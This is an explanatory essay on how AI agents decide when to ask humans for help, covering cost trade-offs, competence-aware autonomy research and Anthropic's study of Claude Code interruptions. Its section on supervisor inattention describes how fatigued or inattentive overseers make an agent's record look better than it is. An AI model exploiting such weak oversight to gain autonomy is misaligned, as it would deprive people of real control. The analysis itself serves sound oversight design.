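The 10 misses cost 200 each, or 2,000 in total. The 40 needless questions cost 8 each, or 320. The useful questions cost another 320, but the agent can't get the help it needs without asking them.

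Misses account for 86% of the avoidable cost, so telling the agent to ask less would be a mistake, though a manager who sees only that half the questions were needless will probably do so. A second agent that asks 120 times, 50% more often than the first, and catches 48 of the 50 cases has less than half the avoidable cost. Its two misses add 400 and its 72 needless questions add 576, for a total of 976.

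Counting correct choices is just as misleading. The first agent is right about whether to ask in 95% of cases, and so is an agent that never asks, even though its 50 misses cost 10,000. The second agent is the best of the three, but it is right in only 92.6% of cases.

If the person always answers correctly, catching one more miss avoids a loss of 200 and adds one useful question, for a net gain of 192. Asking 24 needless questions would cancel that gain, so the designer should make the agent ask more readily as long as this adds fewer than 24 needless questions for each extra miss it catches.

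Asking can also be the right choice even when the question looks needless in hindsight. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of error on each of 100 deliveries. Under the basic rule it should ask every time, and about 90 of the questions will turn out to be needless. But if the dispatcher is wrong 2% of the time, asking costs 1,200 in total, while acting alone costs 2,000. A reviewer should compare the total costs of different rules rather than try to eliminate needless questions.

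### Finding out which decisions needed help

When an agent asks a human to decide, the record doesn't show what the agent would have done alone. The record above would contain 80 questions and 80 answers, but a reviewer couldn't tell which questions were useful and which were needless. The agent can solve this by recording its own best choice before it sees the answer. A language model that reconstructs its choice afterwards may be influenced by the answer.

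The 920 decisions the agent made alone are harder to score. Some errors come to light without a review, as when someone at the wrong depot phones to complain, but others don't. A check of a random 10% of these decisions will find one of the ten misses on average, and has a 35% chance of finding none. It makes sense to check a larger share of the decisions where a mistake would do more harm.

When the stakes are higher, the agent should also have a longer clean record before it gets more freedom. If a reviewer checks *n* similar decisions and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). When a mistake costs 200, asking a person costs 8 and the person is always right, the agent should act alone if its error rate is below 4%, so 75 clean decisions are enough. When a mistake costs 20,000, the error rate has to be below 0.04%, so it takes 7,500 clean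 decisions. These figures assume that the reviewer would have noticed any error.

### A system that learns its own level of autonomy

An agent can do some of this review itself. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a planner that learns from people's responses how much to do alone. It has four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the person does | Feedback the agent can get |
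|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | None |
| Verified autonomy | Allows or refuses the action beforehand | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised autonomy | Watches, and takes over if necessary | An override, or no feedback |
| Unsupervised autonomy | Nothing | None |

The agent uses past feedback to estimate how likely each human response is for a given action, situation and level of autonomy. It then chooses an action and a level together, so a plan might be "cross here, with approval" or "take the long way round, unsupervised". The planner minimizes the sum of three penalties, which are for the action itself, for operating at that level (such as waiting for a remote worker), and for the person's effort. It also accounts for where the agent will be afterwards, since a refusal leaves it in place and an override puts it wherever the person takes it.

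Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, give costs for a simulated car that show how the choice works. Driving manually costs the person 10, considering a request for approval costs 2, and supervising costs 1. A refusal costs the system 3 and an override costs it 10. If we add an invented cost of 3 for the detour that follows a refusal, the expected costs are:

| Chance that the person objects | Ask for approval | Act under supervision | Let the person drive |
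|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 6.0 | 10 |

The car should act under supervision if the person rarely objects, and ask first if they often do. Choosing the action and the level of autonomy together can give a better result than either. For example, if the person objects half the time at a crossing, and the car can avoid it by driving unsupervised on another road that adds 4 to the cost of the trip, it should take that road.

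Basich and colleagues define a system's competence in a situation as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, given how the person actually responds. Competence therefore depends on both the agent and the person. If a supervisor distrusts a capable robot and keeps overriding it, the robot's competence is low. The highest level the person allows isn't always the best, because it may lead to so many overrides that asking first would have a lower expected cost.

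#### Permission to try a higher level

The agent can't learn how a person will respond at a level of autonomy it has never used, so it has to experiment. If it experimented freely, it might cross a busy road unsupervised. Each competence-aware system therefore has a list of the levels it may use for each action in each situation, and it must ask a person before adding a level to the list. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration.

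In one example, a car may overtake a parked truck only under supervision or with more human involvement. It learns that its driver almost never overrides it in daylight with clear visibility and little traffic. The car then asks whether it may overtake unsupervised in those conditions, and a "yes" doesn't cover overtaking at night.

Basich and colleagues prove that a system never uses an autonomy level its supervisor would not allow, provided it starts with only levels the supervisor would allow and always asks before adding one. This doesn't guarantee safety, because a supervisor who overestimates the car might allow levels at which it is dangerous.

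The designer also has to choose the first list. A very short list may keep the system from ever reaching its best level, while a very long one lets it act alone before anyone knows how well it will perform. Basich and colleagues recommend strict limits where failure would cause serious harm, such as near pedestrians, and looser ones where testing has shown little risk.

### Results in simulation

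In the 2020 tests, a simulated robot delivered packages on a campus. It could already move around open areas unsupervised, but at road crossings and doors it had to ask for approval or let a person act. The doors were blue, green or red, and the meaning of the colours changed from building to building, so the robot could learn which doors it was allowed to open only from feedback. This is how its actions were divided among the levels as it repeated one delivery:

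| Level | First run | Run 25 | Run 100 | Run 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| Supervised | none | 50% | none | none |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | none | none |
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25% | 18.2% | 12.5% |

The robot eventually stopped asking for approval, but a person still performed one action in eight. Its expected costs rose during the first few runs, then fell. After about 275 responses from the simulated person, it chose the best level of autonomy in nearly all the situations it could still encounter on that delivery. When the start and destination changed on every run, it needed about 375 responses and 450 runs to do the same across the whole campus.

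In the driving test, an obstacle blocked the car's lane, so the car had to pass in the oncoming lane. It needed approval before entering that lane. Once there, it could not safely stop and wait for an answer, so it relied on a supervisor who could take over. After fewer than 60 responses, the car chose the best level in almost 90% of situations, and it learned to make the whole manoeuvre unsupervised. Because mistakes could be serious, Basich and colleagues limited how far it could generalise. Approval to edge out when an oncoming car was far away did not count as evidence for any other distance.

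The 2022 paper varied how consistent the simulated supervisor was. Even when the supervisor gave the expected response only 80% of the time, the car reached the best level in every situation it could encounter, though it needed about twice as much feedback. It did almost as well with a supervisor who started at 60% and improved with each trip as with one who was consistent from the start. The car also learned to avoid the town centre and the university, where pedestrians and blocked views made it likely to need help.

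These tests are evidence that the method can learn the preferences of a simulated supervisor. They are much weaker evidence that a real car would be safe, because Basich and colleagues assume that the system's model of the road is accurate wherever a supervisor would let it act alone.

### Which features, and which person

A system can choose its level of autonomy well only if it considers the same features of a situation as its supervisor. Basich and colleagues used a campus simulation to test the extension that looks for missing features when a person's responses seem inconsistent. On one repeated delivery, the standard system chose the best level in less than 40% of the situations it visited. The extended system did more than 40 percentage points better, with over 100 fewer responses to learn from.

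The simulation included decoy features. In one building, door colour always matched door size, but the supervisor considered only size. The extended system added the features that mattered and ignored the decoys. But on the repeated delivery, it never learned that visibility mattered at road crossings, because it used only one crossing and had nothing to compare it with.

A missing feature can also leave an agent stuck at too low a level of autonomy. In some of the 2022 tests, the car without the extension stopped trying to understand its passenger and let them drive in many situations it could have handled. After that it received no feedback, so it couldn't correct the mistake. An agent that always hands over the whole action needs an occasional chance to propose one and see how the human responds.

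People differ in what makes them step in. Basich and colleagues measured how 11 features of the situation correlated with three kinds of override by each of two safety drivers in a prototype car. Of the 66 correlations, only two were stronger than 0.4, and the strongest was 0.55. One feature was linked to fewer overrides of one kind by the first driver but more by the second. The result is preliminary because it covers only two drivers, but it suggests that one person's overrides are a poor guide to another's.

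*Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) therefore adds the operator to the model. The system considers who is available, whether they are busy or tired, and how good the connection is. In the paper's simplest example, a robot can reach a destination worth 100 only by crossing ice. An expert can guide it across, but an apprentice can't. A system that doesn't distinguish between the two learns that operators succeed about half the time, so it always settles for a destination worth 10.

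They also simulated a camera drone whose operator was sometimes busy with other drones. The new system learned the best level in every situation, while the older one did so in 78% of them. When both systems had complete information about how the operator would respond, the new one scored 188 and the older one 116, after subtracting a penalty for using the operator's time. That penalty was 24 for the new system and 144 for the older one. The new system always had information about whether the operator was busy, which a real one might lack. A company's software can record how many requests a worker has open, but tiredness is harder to measure.

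### When silence is not approval

All these systems treat a person's response as evidence of how well the agent did. If nobody overrides a supervised action, the system counts that as evidence that the action needs less supervision, even though the supervisor may not have been paying attention.

If 20 of 1,000 supervised actions are faulty, an attentive supervisor who notices 90% of faults will override 18 of them, and an inattentive one who notices 10% will override two. The agent's record will look nine times better under the inattentive supervisor, even though its work is the same.

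Approvals have the same weakness. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, testers refused only 13.6% of them. With the values in the table for the simulated car, an agent should ask for approval only if the person objects more than 25% of the time. A competence-aware system that learned from these testers would therefore ask to run the dangerous commands under supervision instead of seeking approval first. The testers also refused fewer commands as the session went on, so their fatigue would make the agent look increasingly competent.

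One way to estimate how many errors a supervisor misses is to plant harmless ones and count how many they notice. If they catch 5 of 50 planted errors, they are noticing about 10%, so two overrides in the real record suggest about 20 faulty actions. The estimate is rough with such small numbers, and it works only if the planted errors are about as easy to notice as the real ones. Checking results later, when someone can see whether the package arrived or the program ran, doesn't rely on the supervisor's attention.

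A person can override an agent that hasn't made a mistake. Basich and colleagues simulated a passenger who took over from a safely waiting car because another driver was stuck behind it. A system that learns from this passenger will get better at predicting their behaviour but won't learn anything about safe driving. The record is more useful if the person can give a reason with one tap, such as "unsafe", "too slow" or "I'd rather do it myself".

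### Why Claude Code stops

The largest public record of handovers by a software agent is Anthropic's February 2026 study, which covers late 2025 to early 2026. For Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions, and it sampled 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by users. For agents that other companies had built on its models, it examined about a million individual actions but could not connect them into sessions.

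Anthropic didn't sort the reasons for stopping by what the agent lacked. The last column below is an interpretation added to its figures:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Likely shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Complexity, a vague instruction or a goal that resists definition |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Sensing |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Vague instruction |
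| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | Acting, because the agent lacks access |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | None: the agent lacks authority |

The table has no row for unanticipated situations. Some may be counted under requests for diagnostic information, since an agent that gets a strange result may ask the user to look into it. Others can't appear in a table like this, because an agent that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one has no reason to stop.

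Users' interruptions are a better place to look for these misses. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that Claude should have asked or had gone wrong without noticing. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Counting every interruption as a miss would therefore overstate how often Claude failed to ask.

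Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from manually inspecting the data that Claude had classified. The study also covers only one company's models, and mostly software work, which people can test before release. Anthropic notes that agents may be harder to supervise in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

#### How experience changes supervision

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

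In Basich and colleagues' terms, these users are moving from verified to supervised autonomy. A person who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, so interruptions increase when approvals stop, even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before. Anthropic sees the increase as a sign of active monitoring, but adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. A reviewer should compare interruption rates only between people who use the same level of autonomy on similar work.

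People also seem to be less involved in complex work. Among agents built by other companies, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so the record may contain the least human feedback on the tasks where an agent is most likely to need it.

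### Which needs have shrunk

Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions is encouraging because the success rate rose too. A drop alone could have meant that staff had just stopped paying attention. The comparison is loose, because the interventions come from sessions of all kinds, the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, and Claude judged the successes. Staff may also have learned to write better instructions.

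The need for help with complexity has probably shrunk the most, since agents now succeed more often on hard tasks and can complete longer ones in METR's tests. But not all of the new independence comes from better models. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. The increase was steady across model releases, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed.

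A better model doesn't remove the problem of missing access or missing authority. Claude Code users now get fewer approval requests, but that is because Anthropic made an automated check the default, and it handles many requests that used to go to a person.

Questions about vague instructions show no clear sign of becoming rarer. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so an agent that improves may ask just as many questions if its users then give it harder work.

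The study's table covers a single period, so it can't settle the matter for individual reasons. A company with such records could count the reasons again after each change of model, on tasks of the same difficulty. It would need to do this anyway before letting the new model decide as much alone as the old one did, because a record built up with one model is only weak evidence about the next. Basich and colleagues' proof that a system will settle on the right level of autonomy also assumes that the agent's abilities stay the same.
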